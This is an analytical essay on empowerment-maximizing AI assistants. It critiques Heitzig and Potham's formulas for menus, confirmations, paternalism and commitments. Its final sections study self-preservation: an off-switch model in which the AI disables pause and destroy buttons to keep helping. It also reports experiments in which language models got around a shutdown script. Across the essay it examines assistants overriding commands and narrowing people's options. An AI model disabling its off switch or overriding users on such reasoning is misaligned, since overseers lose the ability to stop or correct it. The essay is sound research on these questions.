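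This doesn't fully solve the relabeling problem. Adding the two quantities cancels the term for erratic commands, H(x | s). In the door example, all 24 one-to-one assignments let an observer work out the command from the door's movement, so the second term is zero for each. A baffled user who tried each command equally often would still produce the full 2 bits. A scrambled interface scores lower only if the user's confusion narrows the range of commands or makes their effects harder to trace. That may well happen with real users and continuous controls, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

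The experiments suggest that the score is nonetheless useful. It predicted how well users did in four of five settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.43, on about 540,000 time steps of data from earlier studies in which people typed with their eyes, controlled simulated robot arms or played a video game. In a new study, 12 people used a mouse to steer a cursor to a target while the software rotated the direction of movement by some angle. The system tried up to 30 angles with each person, searching for higher scores. In less than 30 minutes, it found angles that got people to the target faster than random ones did.

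But it tended to settle on one of two interfaces. In one, the cursor moved the same way as the mouse, and in the other it moved the opposite way. One participant said that a half turn was manageable because they imagined doing the opposite of what they normally did, and that a quarter turn was the hardest. Maximizing the score had produced mappings that people could learn, but not necessarily the ones they expected. Participants agreed much more strongly that the interface improved over time when it was the learned one (5.83 on a seven-point scale, against 3.33 for random interfaces). The gap was smaller for "I felt in control" (4.92 against 4.08) and was not statistically significant in such a small group.

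Another result is evidence that maximizing a person's influence doesn't always mean following each command. In some of the earlier data, an assistant helped people land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. It kept them from crashing by ignoring a large fraction of their commands. Reddy and colleagues found that higher influence scores went with worse performance when they measured the player's influence one step ahead, but with better performance when they measured it up to the end of the game, as much as 1,000 steps later. A player who hasn't crashed can still affect where the spacecraft ends up.

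The door example had only one step, so there was nothing to gain from overriding an order. Over many steps, an assistant can increase a person's total influence by refusing an early command that would end that influence. Reddy and colleagues regard the choice of time interval as the main limit on their method's generality, because the designer has to know whether the user wants to control the next moment or the final result. Maximizing capacity therefore favors literal obedience most strongly when the interval is short.

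### Publishing the code

Relabeling doesn't harm people who know the labels, so the assistant could solve most of the problem by telling people how it will respond and committing to those responses. Heitzig and Potham's design gives the assistant a reason to do this. Maximizing channel capacity doesn't, because the score doesn't depend on what people believe.

The difference is large in the door example. Suppose the person has no idea which of the 24 assignments the assistant uses, so they guess. They then reach each position they aim for with probability ¼, and their goal-counting power is log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. If the assistant commits to one assignment and displays it on a sign on the door, a perfectly rational person can get any position they like, and their goal-counting power is 2 bits. The sign raises that measure by 4 bits, but their empowerment is 2 bits both before and after.

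Heitzig and Potham's theorem on commitments generalizes this. They assume that the person's possible goals don't depend on whether the assistant makes a commitment, and that the person considers possible any action the assistant has not ruled out. A person who is unsure what the assistant will do may choose a bad way to pursue a goal. Knowing lets them choose the best way to pursue each goal, so it can't reduce their chances of success, and it strictly improves those chances whenever the best way depends on what the assistant does.

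For a perfectly rational person, though, any of the 24 assignments works equally well once it is on the sign, so the assistant could commit to opening the door when someone says "close". The model can rule this out only if it allows for habit, as the one in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper does. Suppose the person reads the sign 80% of the time and otherwise says what they are used to saying. If every command does something other than its ordinary meaning, the person can reach each position with probability 0.8 and has log₂(4 × 0.64), or about 1.36 bits. With the ordinary meanings, habit and sign agree, and the person has 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham also expect the assistant to follow social norms that people generally rely on, and the shared meaning of words is plausibly such a norm. An assistant with a good model of people's habits and expectations would then take "open" to mean open, but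 the designers have to supply that model.

Commitments also raise the question of which commands should exist. Heitzig and Potham describe an assistant with a limited number of buttons, each of which it can label with one of its own policies. It starts with one randomly chosen goal per button and works out the best policy for each. It then assigns every other possible goal to the button that serves it best, recalculates the policies, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The resulting small menu covers the person's possible goals about as well as a menu of that size can. The assistant does exactly what each button's label says, but it has also chosen which commands the person can give.

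### Asking before it acts

The other departure from literal obedience is asking for confirmation, which Heitzig and Potham's assistant does once when the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time. Their general formula shows when it would ask more or less often. Suppose the person wants either A or B, errs with probability ε, and must state the order k times in agreement before the assistant acts. With one time step per statement, their capability to attain either goal is

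C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / [1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)].

The numerator is the discounted chance that all k statements are correct the first time. The expression in parentheses is the chance that they disagree, and dividing by the denominator accounts for any further attempts. For the earlier case, with γ = 0.99 and a 10% error rate, the trade-off between errors and delay looks like this.

| Times the person states the order | Discounted chance of success | Chance of the wrong action | Average time steps | Goal-counting power (bits) |
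|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.1% | 4.1 | 0.88 |

A third statement would prevent most of the remaining errors, but that benefit would not make up for the delay. With γ = 0.999, three statements are best.

The assistant's behavior depends heavily on how reliable it thinks the person is. At an error rate of 1%, it obeys immediately, just as a maximizer of discounted capacity would. At 20% or 40%, it asks for two confirmations. At 50%, it goes back to obeying immediately, because the person's answers are random and asking again would reveal nothing. It's odd for an assistant to act at once on an order it considers random, but in this model it can choose only how many statements to require, not whether to act at all. Heitzig and Potham argue that it will "eventually obey" because the person could not otherwise attain the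 goal. That is a good reason when the person wants A or B, but the example leaves out the possibility that they would be better off with neither.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is fair for a slip of the tongue or a misread button but not for a false belief. A person who orders the assistant to delete a folder because they wrongly believe it contains only duplicates will say yes every time the assistant asks "Are you sure?" If the person is wrong 10% of the time and the same false belief lies behind every answer, the discounted chance of success falls from 0.891 with one statement to 0.882 with two and 0.873 with three, so an assistant that modeled this correctly would not ask at all.

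The assistant would do better to tell the person that there are no other copies. This could raise their chance of getting what they want more than any number of repeated questions, so the goal-based score should favor it. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to provide useful information, but they describe this as an intuition and don't analyze it. The assistant would also need a detailed model of what the person knows, which is much more than the single error rate in the example.

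### When the person confirms a harmful order

None of this stops a person who means to do harm. They can give the order and confirm it, and the assistant will obey as promptly as it would for anyone else. In the confirmation example, the assistant also counts only the person's present power, so what happens after it acts doesn't affect its score.

An assistant that counts later power may withhold the means of self-harm, and it is even less likely to provide the means of harming others. In both cases it refuses because it predicts a loss of power, but many harms involve little or no such loss. Suppose someone asks the assistant to send a cruel message to a grieving friend. The friend would be hurt but could still do almost everything they could do before. The sender would lose an option if the assistant declined. Unless the list of possible goals includes not receiving such messages, sending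 the message scores higher than refusing.

The assistant's commitments also affect whether it can refuse. If it has bound itself to carry out any confirmed order, it can't refuse one after seeing what it is. If it has publicly excluded certain orders, people know which ones it will refuse, but it is no longer literally obedient, and it chose the exclusions itself by estimating their effect on the score.

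In Asimov's fiction, the first law overrides the second. Salge and Polani explain why such a strict ranking doesn't carry over to their measures. The robot can nearly always do something that raises human empowerment slightly, so if that measure had absolute priority, the robot would never act on the others. The alternative is a weighted sum, which lets compliance outweigh some loss of human empowerment. For instance, suppose a bit of transfer empowerment counts half as much as a bit of human empowerment, and refusing a type of order would reduce transfer empowerment by 2 bits. The robot will then carry out such orders as long as they reduce human empowerment by less than 1 bit.

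## The case that it decides which options people have

An empowerment maximizer could carry out every instruction exactly and still settle most of what happens, because it works out which options would give people the highest empowerment score and then arranges the world so that people have those options. Similarly, whoever writes a restaurant's menu has a large say in what people eat there, even if the kitchen never refuses an order.

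This is harder to notice than an assistant refusing an order, because people can't easily tell which orders a different assistant would have let them give.

### How long the menu is

Heitzig and Potham count it in their design's favor that the assistant keeps menus short enough not to overwhelm people. Their formula for the chance of picking the wanted item out of k, e^β / (e^β + k − 1), gives that item a weight of e^β and each of the others a weight of 1, so a higher β means a more dependable chooser. With k possible goals, all equally attainable, goal-counting power is

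I(k) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1).

A longer menu raises the first term and makes the last one a bigger drag. The two effects balance when 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), which gives

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With ζ = 2 and whole numbers of items, the best menus are as follows.

| β | Chance of picking the right one of two items | Items offered | Chance of getting the wanted item from that menu | Goal-counting power (bits) |
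|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 2 | 88% | 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 73% | 2 | 73% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The person in the last row has no choice. When someone can get each of two items with probability q, offering both gives log₂(2q²) bits. This is below zero when q is less than about 71%, so the assistant prefers to offer that person a single item.

A lot therefore depends on how the assistant rates people's ability to choose. Heitzig and Potham suggest that β could vary with the situation and that the assistant could estimate it from observations. They cite research that classifies mental workload from brain recordings. An assistant with such a model has a reason to put people in situations where they choose well, for example by letting someone sleep before they sign a contract. But a low rating may be hard to challenge, because a person with only one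 option cannot show that they could handle two.

The formula's preference for short menus depends on ζ as well as on people finding long menus confusing. With ζ = 1, a longer menu always scores higher. Suppose there are 100 items, β is 3, and the person is equally likely to want any of them. From the full menu, they get what they want 17% of the time. If the assistant offers 19 items at random, the wanted one is on the menu 19% of the time and they pick it in 53% of those cases, so they succeed only 10% of the time. The short menu still scores higher with ζ = 2, because a few dependable options then count as more power than many undependable ones. Heitzig and Potham chose this exponent largely for its formal symmetry, but it determines how many options the assistant removes. At ζ = 1.5 the assistant would offer 38 items, and at ζ = 3 it would offer 10.

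The formula also doesn't determine *which* 19 items remain. The score depends only on how attainable the goals are, so if all 100 items are equally easy to provide, the roughly 10²⁰ ways of choosing 19 of them get the same score.

However, this calculation covers only a single flat list. If the assistant could sort the 100 items into ten categories of ten, the same model of human choice would give the person about 3.4 bits, compared with 2.4 for the short list, and every item would still be available. An assistant that can organize options therefore has less reason to remove them than the formula implies, though someone still has to draw up the categories.

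### Dangerous options

Heitzig and Potham's condition for giving a person the means of self-harm is that the person will most probably not use them that way. The threshold for "most probably" can be very strict, though the condition sounds lenient.

Suppose someone has 16 options in each of ten periods and asks an AI assistant for a motorcycle, which would give them a seventeenth. A serious crash after the first period would leave them with 2 options in each of the remaining nine. If we set the adjustable exponents to 1 and ignore discounting, the penalty in each period is 1 divided by the number of options. Without the motorcycle, the total is 10/16, or 0.625. With it, the total is 10/17, or about 0.59, if the person doesn't crash, and 1/17 + 9/2, or about 4.56, if they do. So the assistant provides the motorcycle only if it estimates the chance of a serious crash at less than about 0.9%.

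The threshold is about 18.5% for someone who starts with 4 options and about 0.06% for someone who starts with 64. An extra option adds less to the score of a person who already has many, and that person loses more in an accident. So the assistant would let people with few options take large risks and would be extremely protective of everyone else. It would be strange for designers to adopt this policy without having decided on it.

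The calculation also leaves out whether the rider accepts the risk. A mountaineer who understands the odds and chooses to climb gets the same treatment as a beginner who doesn't know them. Protecting *other* people isn't paternalism, though, and most people would probably welcome it.

The assistant may be able to keep people from buying motorcycles without refusing anyone. If it also plans what the local shops stock, it can ensure that they carry none.

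### Which differences count

All of these scores depend on counting something, so somebody has to decide what counts as one option. Suppose an assistant manages a small town's budget. The town has a library with 64 books and a swimming pool, and closing the pool would pay for two more books. If each book is a separate goal and swimming is another, closing the pool raises the residents' score from log₂ 65 to log₂ 66. If the list contains only "read something" and "go swimming", closing the pool lowers their score from 1 bit to 0. An assistant that maximizes the score would therefore close the pool if it had the first list and keep it open if it had the second.

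Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that treats every possible state of the world model as a goal. This removes the need for a separate list of goals, but it makes the choice of how detailed the model is more important, because that now determines how many goals there are. If the model distinguishes between books but records only whether someone is at the pool, the residents lose their pool anyway.

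*Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, an essay on how AI might help people while judging as little as possible on their behalf, illustrates the problem with an apple on a table. Cutting it into eighths could give a person more power, because there are more things to pick up, or less, because they can no longer have a whole apple. For an assistant that looks one step ahead, a whole apple that the person can take or leave counts as 1 bit of empowerment. If the apple is cut and only the number of slices they take matters, there are nine possible outcomes, or 3.2 bits. If it matters which slices they take, there are 256, or 8 bits. But if the only goal on the list is to have a whole apple, cutting it removes that option.

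Economists met a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer. They started from three plausible axioms:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
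- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies these axioms is by number of options. For example, they imply that having a train and a bus ties with having a car and a bicycle. The train alone ties with the car alone, so adding the bus to both means that train-and-bus ties with car-and-bus. The bus alone ties with the bicycle alone, so adding the car to both means that car-and-bus ties with car-and-bicycle. Train-and-bus therefore ties with car-and-bicycle, and similar steps show that any two sets of the same size tie. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the result a "naive principle".

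One objection is that counting ignores similarity. Having only a red car counts as offering the same freedom as having only a train. If we add a blue car to both, the third axiom implies that a red car and a blue car offer as much freedom as a train and a blue car, which few people would accept. Another objection is that counting ignores quality. The first axiom treats someone who can only have a good dinner as being as free as someone who can only have a beating. One could reply that they differ in welfare and that neither is free in any interesting sense, but this is harder to maintain when one person chooses among three good dinners and the other among three beatings.

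Both objections apply to human empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's axioms for individual power include close versions of all three of these, so their score also reduces to counting when goals are certain and immediate. A designer can avoid the objections by merging the two cars into one goal or removing the beatings from the list, but that means making the value judgments that the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

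### What the likeliest button does

Even when every option is available, the way the assistant arranges them can determine what people get. The control panel that its owner can't operate was an extreme case. In a milder case, a panel has 16 clearly labeled buttons, but the person reads the labels only half the time and otherwise presses the large button in the middle. They can attain the outcome under the large button with certainty and each of the other 15 with probability ½. With ζ = 2, their goal-counting power is therefore log₂(1 + 15 × ¼), or about 2.25 bits, while their empowerment is 4 bits.

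The assistant can put any outcome under the large button without changing either score. If the person is equally likely to want any of the 16 outcomes, the one under that button will happen 53% of the time, so the assistant can choose which outcome is most common.

Human officials face the same choice when they set the default for a pension plan, and they usually try to guess what most people would want. A goal-agnostic assistant can't do this, because it ignores which goals are likely. If it looks ahead, it will break the tie by choosing whatever leaves the person more options later, so it would probably make saving the default.

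Goal-counting power limits how far this can go. The person's score is 0.2 bits if they read the labels only 10% of the time and 3.7 bits if they read them 90% of the time, so the assistant has a reason to make the labels easier to read or to remove the large button. A maximizer of channel capacity has no such reason, because the person's empowerment is 4 bits in every case.

Heitzig and Potham's method for assigning policies to a limited number of buttons gives more buttons to goals with many close variants, and someone with an unusual goal has to use whichever button serves it least badly. Because the method starts from random goals, two copies of the same assistant could offer the same person different options.

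### A person who wants to die

Jacob Cannell argued in an online essay that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values, because people with very different values would all benefit in the long run from more health, knowledge, wealth and influence. In the comments, JenniferRM raised the case of someone who doesn't want more of anything. This person has spent 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then decides to end their life. What would an assistant do if its only objective was to keep this person's power high?

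Cannell replied that an AI working only to empower them would not want them to give up, but that by then it might have made them so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered. He added that an AI empowering humanity as a whole might accept some suicides because they would hardly change total empowerment.

Zhao, in *All of Stephen Zhao's Comments + Replies*, treats the suicide case as one example of a general problem, which is that people sometimes want to commit to a decision even though it reduces their power. Zhao's other examples are tourists who travel deep into the ocean in a submarine and environmental protesters who let others tie them to a tree. Cannell accepts that the suicide case is important but argues that it supports his proposal. In his view, any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, so an empowerment maximizer passes a "litmus test" by doing the same.

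His main argument concerns Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray gives him a benign tumor that makes him suicidal. Before the accident, Bob would want someone to prevent it, and afterward he would probably agree to a treatment that removed its effects. Cannell argued more generally that most people who want to die are suffering, and would rather end the suffering and live if they believed they could. He also expected people who knew more and could see further ahead to care more about the long term, and pointed out that most people don't want others to kill themselves.

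Bob's case is a persuasive reason for an assistant to offer treatment. But JenniferRM's example contains no tumor and no suffering that a treatment could remove. Cannell also lets Bob's earlier wishes override his later ones, however long ago the accident happened. If that principle held generally, an assistant could override any change of mind that the person's earlier self would have rejected, including a religious conversion. This fits badly with a proposal that appeals partly because it lets people's goals change.

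Another reason to doubt that this test succeeds is that an empowerment maximizer would prevent Bob's death even if he were calm, well informed and terminally ill, because death would still reduce his options. It gives the answer Cannell wants in Bob's case without considering anything that makes the case persuasive. Zhao replied that euthanasia is legal in several countries and, in his opinion, sometimes the moral choice. Heitzig and Potham's assistant might leave the option open to people it expected not to use it, but that doesn't help anyone who wants it.

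JenniferRM replied to Cannell that if people have to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something they might validly want, designers still have the corrigibility problem that empowerment was supposed to solve. Cannell answered that no negotiation would be necessary, because such an AI would act to give people more choice. That is true of choices that preserve people's power, but the dispute is about a choice that does not preserve it.

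### Open doors and doorkeepers

A distinction from the philosophy of freedom helps explain why Cannell and his critics talk past each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes one view in which liberty is simply about how many doors are open to a person, and another in which it is more about going through the right doors for the right reasons. Someone driven by a passion they would rather be rid of may be free in the first sense but not in the second.

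Empowerment starts as a measure of how many options a person has. Cannell's defense of preventing Bob's suicide appeals instead to what Bob would want if he were really himself. Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, called these two views negative and positive freedom, and warned that people had used the positive concept to control and repress others. Rulers who claim to know what a person's true self wants can ignore what the person says.

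Even counting every option open to a person may miss part of what makes them free. Thomas Hobbes required only that the option a person prefers be open. Berlin objected that people could then free themselves just by learning to want whatever they could get, so he required every option to be open. Pettit (2011), in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference*, argues similarly against Berlin that if open options were enough, people could free themselves by flattering whoever had the power to close them. He concludes that freedom also requires that nobody have the power to close options, which he calls nondomination.

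One of Pettit's examples is the marriage in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora's husband forbids her macaroons but otherwise lets her do almost anything a woman of her time could wish to do. Pettit thinks she is still unfree, because she can do these things only as long as her husband allows it.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment could put people in Nora's position. Suppose it can either manage 16 options that it could withdraw at any time or set up 8 that nobody can withdraw, and that a withdrawal would leave the person with a single option. Over one future period, with the exponents set to 1, the assistant prefers to manage the 16 if it puts the chance of withdrawing them below 1 in 15. An assistant that expects to behave well will therefore keep the power to withdraw them. Pettit's objection still applies when that chance is small, because he objects to the doorkeeper having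 the power, even if the doorkeeper never uses it.

Commitments could partly meet this objection. If an assistant binds itself never to remove an option, it no longer controls whether people have that option. But Heitzig and Potham's assistant makes the commitments that raise its score, so it would have no reason to give up a power it expected to use well.

A defender of the design could say that Pettit asks too much, since banks, hospitals and landlords also have discretion over people's options, and few people want to live without them. That is a fair point in general, but people can often take a bank to court, move their money elsewhere or vote for stricter laws. The comparison supports the design only if people can also find out which options the assistant withheld and change the rules it used to withhold them.

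### The case for asking less about what people value

The main reply is that every assistant shapes people's options, and a goal-agnostic one imposes less than the alternatives. *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment* develops this reply as a way to "un-ask" the question of what humans value. It starts from the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things designers might align an AI with, including literal instructions, intentions, the preferences people reveal by their behavior, the preferences they would have if better informed, their well-being, and what is morally right. For many of these targets, the AI has to interpret or correct what the person asked for. If such an AI becomes powerful enough, its interpretations could become very hard to change, which is what the title means by value lock-in.

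An assistant that tries to widen people's choices makes fewer of these decisions. It doesn't need to know whether a person would be better off married, or whether they really want the second drink. The essay contrasts this with training systems to avoid particular kinds of content, which it describes as taking a stance on specific ethical questions. But it also calls neutrality about values "kind of paradoxical", since protecting people's meaningful choices requires a view about which choices are meaningful. Designers can't avoid this problem by making the AI completely uncertain about value, because it would then have no basis for acting.

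So the claim can be at most that goal-agnosticism imposes *less*, and that claim has some merit. The designers still choose the list of goals, the exponent ζ and how far ahead the assistant looks, but they can publish those choices before anyone uses the system, and people can argue about them. A system that infers each person's goals makes millions of judgments that nobody else sees. The goal-agnostic system's estimate of β is an exception, because it can also differ from person to person.

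Neutrality also makes the people it is meant to respect less likely to get what they want. In the 100-item example, suppose an assistant that learns preferences can choose 19 items that include the wanted one 90% of the time. The person then gets what they want in about 47% of cases, compared with 10% when the assistant picks 19 without regard to their tastes. Most people would choose the first assistant, at least until their tastes changed and the things they now wanted were no longer among the options.

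An obvious safeguard for either assistant is a button that shows everything it left out. In Heitzig and Potham's model of choice, adding this button to the 19-item menu lowers the person's power from 2.40 to 2.33 bits. The person can press it by mistake, and because the longer list is so hard to use, someone who wants one of the 81 missing items presses the button only about 9% of the time. The loss is tiny, and many people would accept it to see what they were missing. But an assistant that maximized the score would leave the button out, so the designers would have to require it.

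## What an empowerment maximizer does with its off switch

An AI that maximizes a person's power has to weigh what an off switch is worth to that person against the help they would lose by using it. Heitzig and Potham analyze this trade-off in a small model. Their result, Proposition 10, is the most direct test of whether such an AI stays correctable.

### Two buttons and six states

The model has one person, one AI and two buttons. The pause button stops the AI until the person releases it, and the destroy button stops it for good. While the AI is running, it can enable or disable either button.

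The person has y bits of power while the AI is running and x bits while it isn't, so the AI adds d = y − x bits. Each working button adds one more bit. With a working pause button, the person can combine any other goal with "the AI is paused" or "the AI is running", which doubles the number of goals they can attain. This gives six possible states.

| | Neither button works | Only pause works | Both work |
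|---|---|---|---|
| AI running | y | y + 1 | y + 2 |
| AI paused | (cannot happen) | x + 1 | x + 2 |
| AI destroyed | x | x | x |

The AI expects the person to choose "paused" with probability p at every step where they can, and to press a working destroy button with probability q. In the proof, p is the same whether the AI is running or paused, so if the destroy button is disabled, p is also the share of time the AI expects to spend paused. Neither probability depends on what the person wants or on how well the AI is doing.

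The AI chooses among disabling both buttons, enabling only the pause button and enabling both. Whichever is best once stays best, so it only has to compare three totals. Write u(I) for the score of one step in which the person has I bits, and γ for the AI's discount factor. The totals are then:

- neither button: u(y) / (1 − γ)
- pause only: [(1 − γp) u(y + 1) + γp u(x + 1)] / (1 − γ)
- both buttons: [(1 − γp) u(y + 2) + γp u(x + 2) + γq u(x) / (1 − γ)] / [1 − γ(1 − q)]

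These formulas follow from the six states. In the last formula, the term with q is divided by 1 − γ an extra time because destruction is permanent. With γ = 0.99, losing the AI forever counts as much as losing it for 100 steps.

### The published result

Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most parameter values the AI will disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working. It disables the pause button too if p, q or y − x is too large. It leaves both working only if it thinks the person is very unlikely to press destroy. In their numerical example, y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99. Unless q is negligible, the AI then disables the destroy button, and it allows pausing only if p is below about 1/11.

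Heitzig and Potham had already analyzed the two buttons in their 2025 paper. They acknowledge that an AI that considers itself very helpful "might even disable the pause button", but present this as a remote possibility. They report that, with y = 100 and a 1% chance per step of each button being pressed, the AI would disable both buttons only if x were about 1.

That figure comes from a formula that includes the chance that the person destroys the AI while it is paused, but leaves out the chance that they destroy it while it is running. Adding the missing term gives a threshold of about 49, which matches the result from the formulas in the 2026 paper. So in this example an AI that slightly more than doubled the number of goals a person could attain would stop them from pausing it, even if it expected to spend only 1% of its time paused.

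### Bits and numbers of goals

The 2026 proof has a larger problem with its units. It sets the score of a step to −I^(−ξη), where I is power in bits and the exponents ξ and η control how strongly the AI avoids unequal power between people and between moments. But the paper's earlier definitions give a score of −2^(−ξηI). If ξ and η are both 1, a step with 100 bits of power scores −1/100 in the proof but −1/2¹⁰⁰ under the definitions.

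The mismatch probably comes from the 2025 version, in which Heitzig and Potham measured x and y as numbers of attainable goals and each button added one goal. The negative power is correct for those units, and the formulas then give 1/11. But the AI in the example then raises the person's power only from 6.49 to 6.64 bits, and a pause button is worth about 0.014 bits. The 2026 paper states x and y in bits and makes each button worth a full bit, but keeps the old score.

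Neither paper contains the recalculation that follows, which applies the 2026 definitions to the same six states with ξη = 1. Take the penalty for a step with the AI running and no buttons as 1 unit. A working pause button adds a bit and so halves the penalty to ½. While the AI is paused, the person has d fewer bits, so the penalty is 2^d times as large, or ½ × 2^d. Ignoring discounting, enabling the button is better if

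½ [(1 − p) + p 2^d] < 1,

which means that p must be less than 1/(2^d − 1). Discounting changes this slightly, because the person can't pause the AI until the step after it enables the button. The exact condition is

p < 1 / (γ(2^d − 1)).

In the proof, the corresponding rule for large x and y is p < 1/(γd). The two rules agree when the AI adds 1 bit, but they diverge quickly as the AI adds more bits.

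| Power the AI adds, d (bits) | Highest p at which it allows pausing, by the proof's rule | Highest p by the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any |
| 2 | 51% | 34% |
| 3 | 34% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.0001% |

The row for d = 3 covers the earlier example of a person with 1 bit alone and 4 bits with an assistant. The assistant leaves the button working if it expects to spend 10% of its time paused, but disables the button if it expects to spend 20%.

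With the published simulation's values read as bits, the threshold falls from about 9% to about 0.1%. If each step lasts a day, the AI would disable the pause button when it expected to be paused for more than about one day in 1,000. The AI is even less willing to enable the destroy button. If p is negligible and γ = 0.99, an AI that adds 3 bits enables it only if q is below about 1 in 3,000 per step, and one that adds 10 bits only if q is below about 1 in 400,000.

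Proposition 10 is still true as worded, because its only claim is that the AI allows pausing unless p, q or y − x is "too large". But ten bits is the difference between having one option and having 1,024, so "too large" now covers a lot of what people would want from a capable AI.

### Being useful as a reason to stay on

The case for correctability included the hope that the most capable systems would have the strongest reason to stay open to direction. In this model, that holds for most orders but not for the request to stop, because complying would end the AI's help. The more the AI helps, the stronger its reason to refuse that request.

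This differs from the usual account of why an AI would protect itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reconstructs that account as an argument from instrumental convergence, in which systems with nearly any goal will tend to avoid shutdown because staying on helps them achieve it. Thorstad objects that a system may also value people's preferences and well-being, which could outweigh self-preservation. This is a reasonable objection to the general argument, but it gives little reassurance about an empowerment maximizer, because its only goal is entirely about people and that goal gives it a reason to stay on.

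Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can make a shutdown button more or less likely to be pressed. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterward. Heitzig and Potham's AI does care, because it loses one bit at every step while the button is disabled. That bit is the only difference between the two agents in this model, and it stays the same size whether the AI manages a calendar or a power grid.

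Some language models have also resisted shutdown while they had a task to finish. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad reviews, thirteen models worked through math problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when told how to comply or why they were being shut down.

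Thorstad takes these results as a reason to give clear instructions, and doubts that they show much about catastrophic cases. The results also concern systems that nobody had trained to maximize human power. Clearer instructions would make little difference in Proposition 10, where the AI already understands what the pause button is for and disables it after calculating that people have more power without the button.

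### A press that means nothing

In the off-switch game, the robot lets the person stop it because it can learn something about its plan from their decision. In Proposition 10, the person pauses the AI with the same probability whether it is working perfectly or about to ruin them. The AI therefore learns nothing about its plan from being paused, and it lacks the robot's reason to allow it.

Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Thornley's theorem, using the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to, because its general preference differs from its preference once its owner has asked. Similarly, an AI that would rather keep running may prefer to stop once asked, because the request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous.

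A shutdown request can help an empowerment maximizer only if it is evidence about how the AI's actions affect people's power. Because the AI is goal-agnostic, a press of the off switch can't be evidence that it has the person's goal wrong, but it could still be evidence that the AI is wrong about the world and that its next action would leave people with less power than it expects.

Suppose a person has 1 bit of empowerment alone and 11 with the AI, and pauses the AI 1% of the time when it is working well. By the recalculated rule, the AI disables the button, because 1% exceeds the threshold of 0.1%. Now suppose the AI sometimes develops a fault that leaves the person with 0 bits for a step unless they pause the AI, and that they catch 90% of these faults. Ignoring discounting, the AI keeps the button working if it estimates the chance of a fault at more than about 0.33% per step. If the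 person instead paused the AI 1% of the time whether or not it was faulty, that estimate would have to exceed about 23%.

So a modest amount of self-doubt is enough to reverse the result, if the AI also believes people can tell when it has gone wrong. An AI that puts its chance of a fault at 0.1% will still disable the button. Heitzig and Potham's suggested hedge against corruption of the AI could provide enough doubt, but Proposition 10 doesn't include that hedge.

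### Help that can wait

Another assumption makes the AI look more resistant than the definitions imply. The proof gives the person x + 1 bits while the AI is paused, as if everything they needed the AI for had become unattainable. But Heitzig and Potham define a person's capability by what that person can achieve from now on. Someone who has paused the only AI that can paint their fence can still release the button and have the fence painted a little later.

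With a human discount factor of 0.99 and ζ = 2, a one-step delay reduces human empowerment by 0.03 bits, far less than the one bit the pause button adds. The AI therefore leaves the pause button working, however useful its help is, unless it expects to spend nearly all its time paused. It still disables the destroy button in most cases, because destruction can't be undone. So Heitzig and Potham's conclusion holds up better than their proof when the AI's help can wait.

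If the AI's help can't be delayed, as when it runs a ventilator or steers a car, a pause does remove most of what the person could do, and the button is worth less than a full bit. In the example where the person can get 2 outcomes alone and 16 with the assistant, the button would add a full bit only if they could get all 16 with the AI either paused or running, which makes 32 combinations. A paused AI can't deliver the 14 extra outcomes, so there are only 18 combinations, and the button adds 0.17 bits. With 0.17 bits in place of 1 for both the running and the paused state, the AI allows pausing only if p is below about 1.8%, compared with 14% before.

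The AI therefore resists a pause most when people rely on it from moment to moment. This is sensible for a working ventilator with a confused patient, but much less so for an AI that may be managing a city's electricity badly.

### Changing the score

Designers could also assign the switch a higher value, b bits. The AI then allows pausing if γp(2^d − 1) is less than 2^b − 1. For an AI that adds 10 bits and expects to spend 10% of its time paused, b has to be at least 6.7, as if the button gave the person about 100 times as many attainable goals. The designers would be choosing b to get the result they wanted, and they would have to raise it each time the AI became more useful.

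Changing how the AI adds up power over time also has a large effect. Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow it to simply add the bits from each step, without the heavy penalty for moments of low power. A pause then removes d bits and the button adds 1, so the AI allows pausing whenever p is below 1/(γd). This is the rule in the proof for large x and y, and for an AI that adds 10 bits it raises the limit from 0.1% to 10%. The penalty makes the AI reluctant to let people pause it, but it also gives people a protection the designers wanted against the AI's other plans. Without the penalty, the AI would accept a period in which people had no power at all if they had enough at other times.

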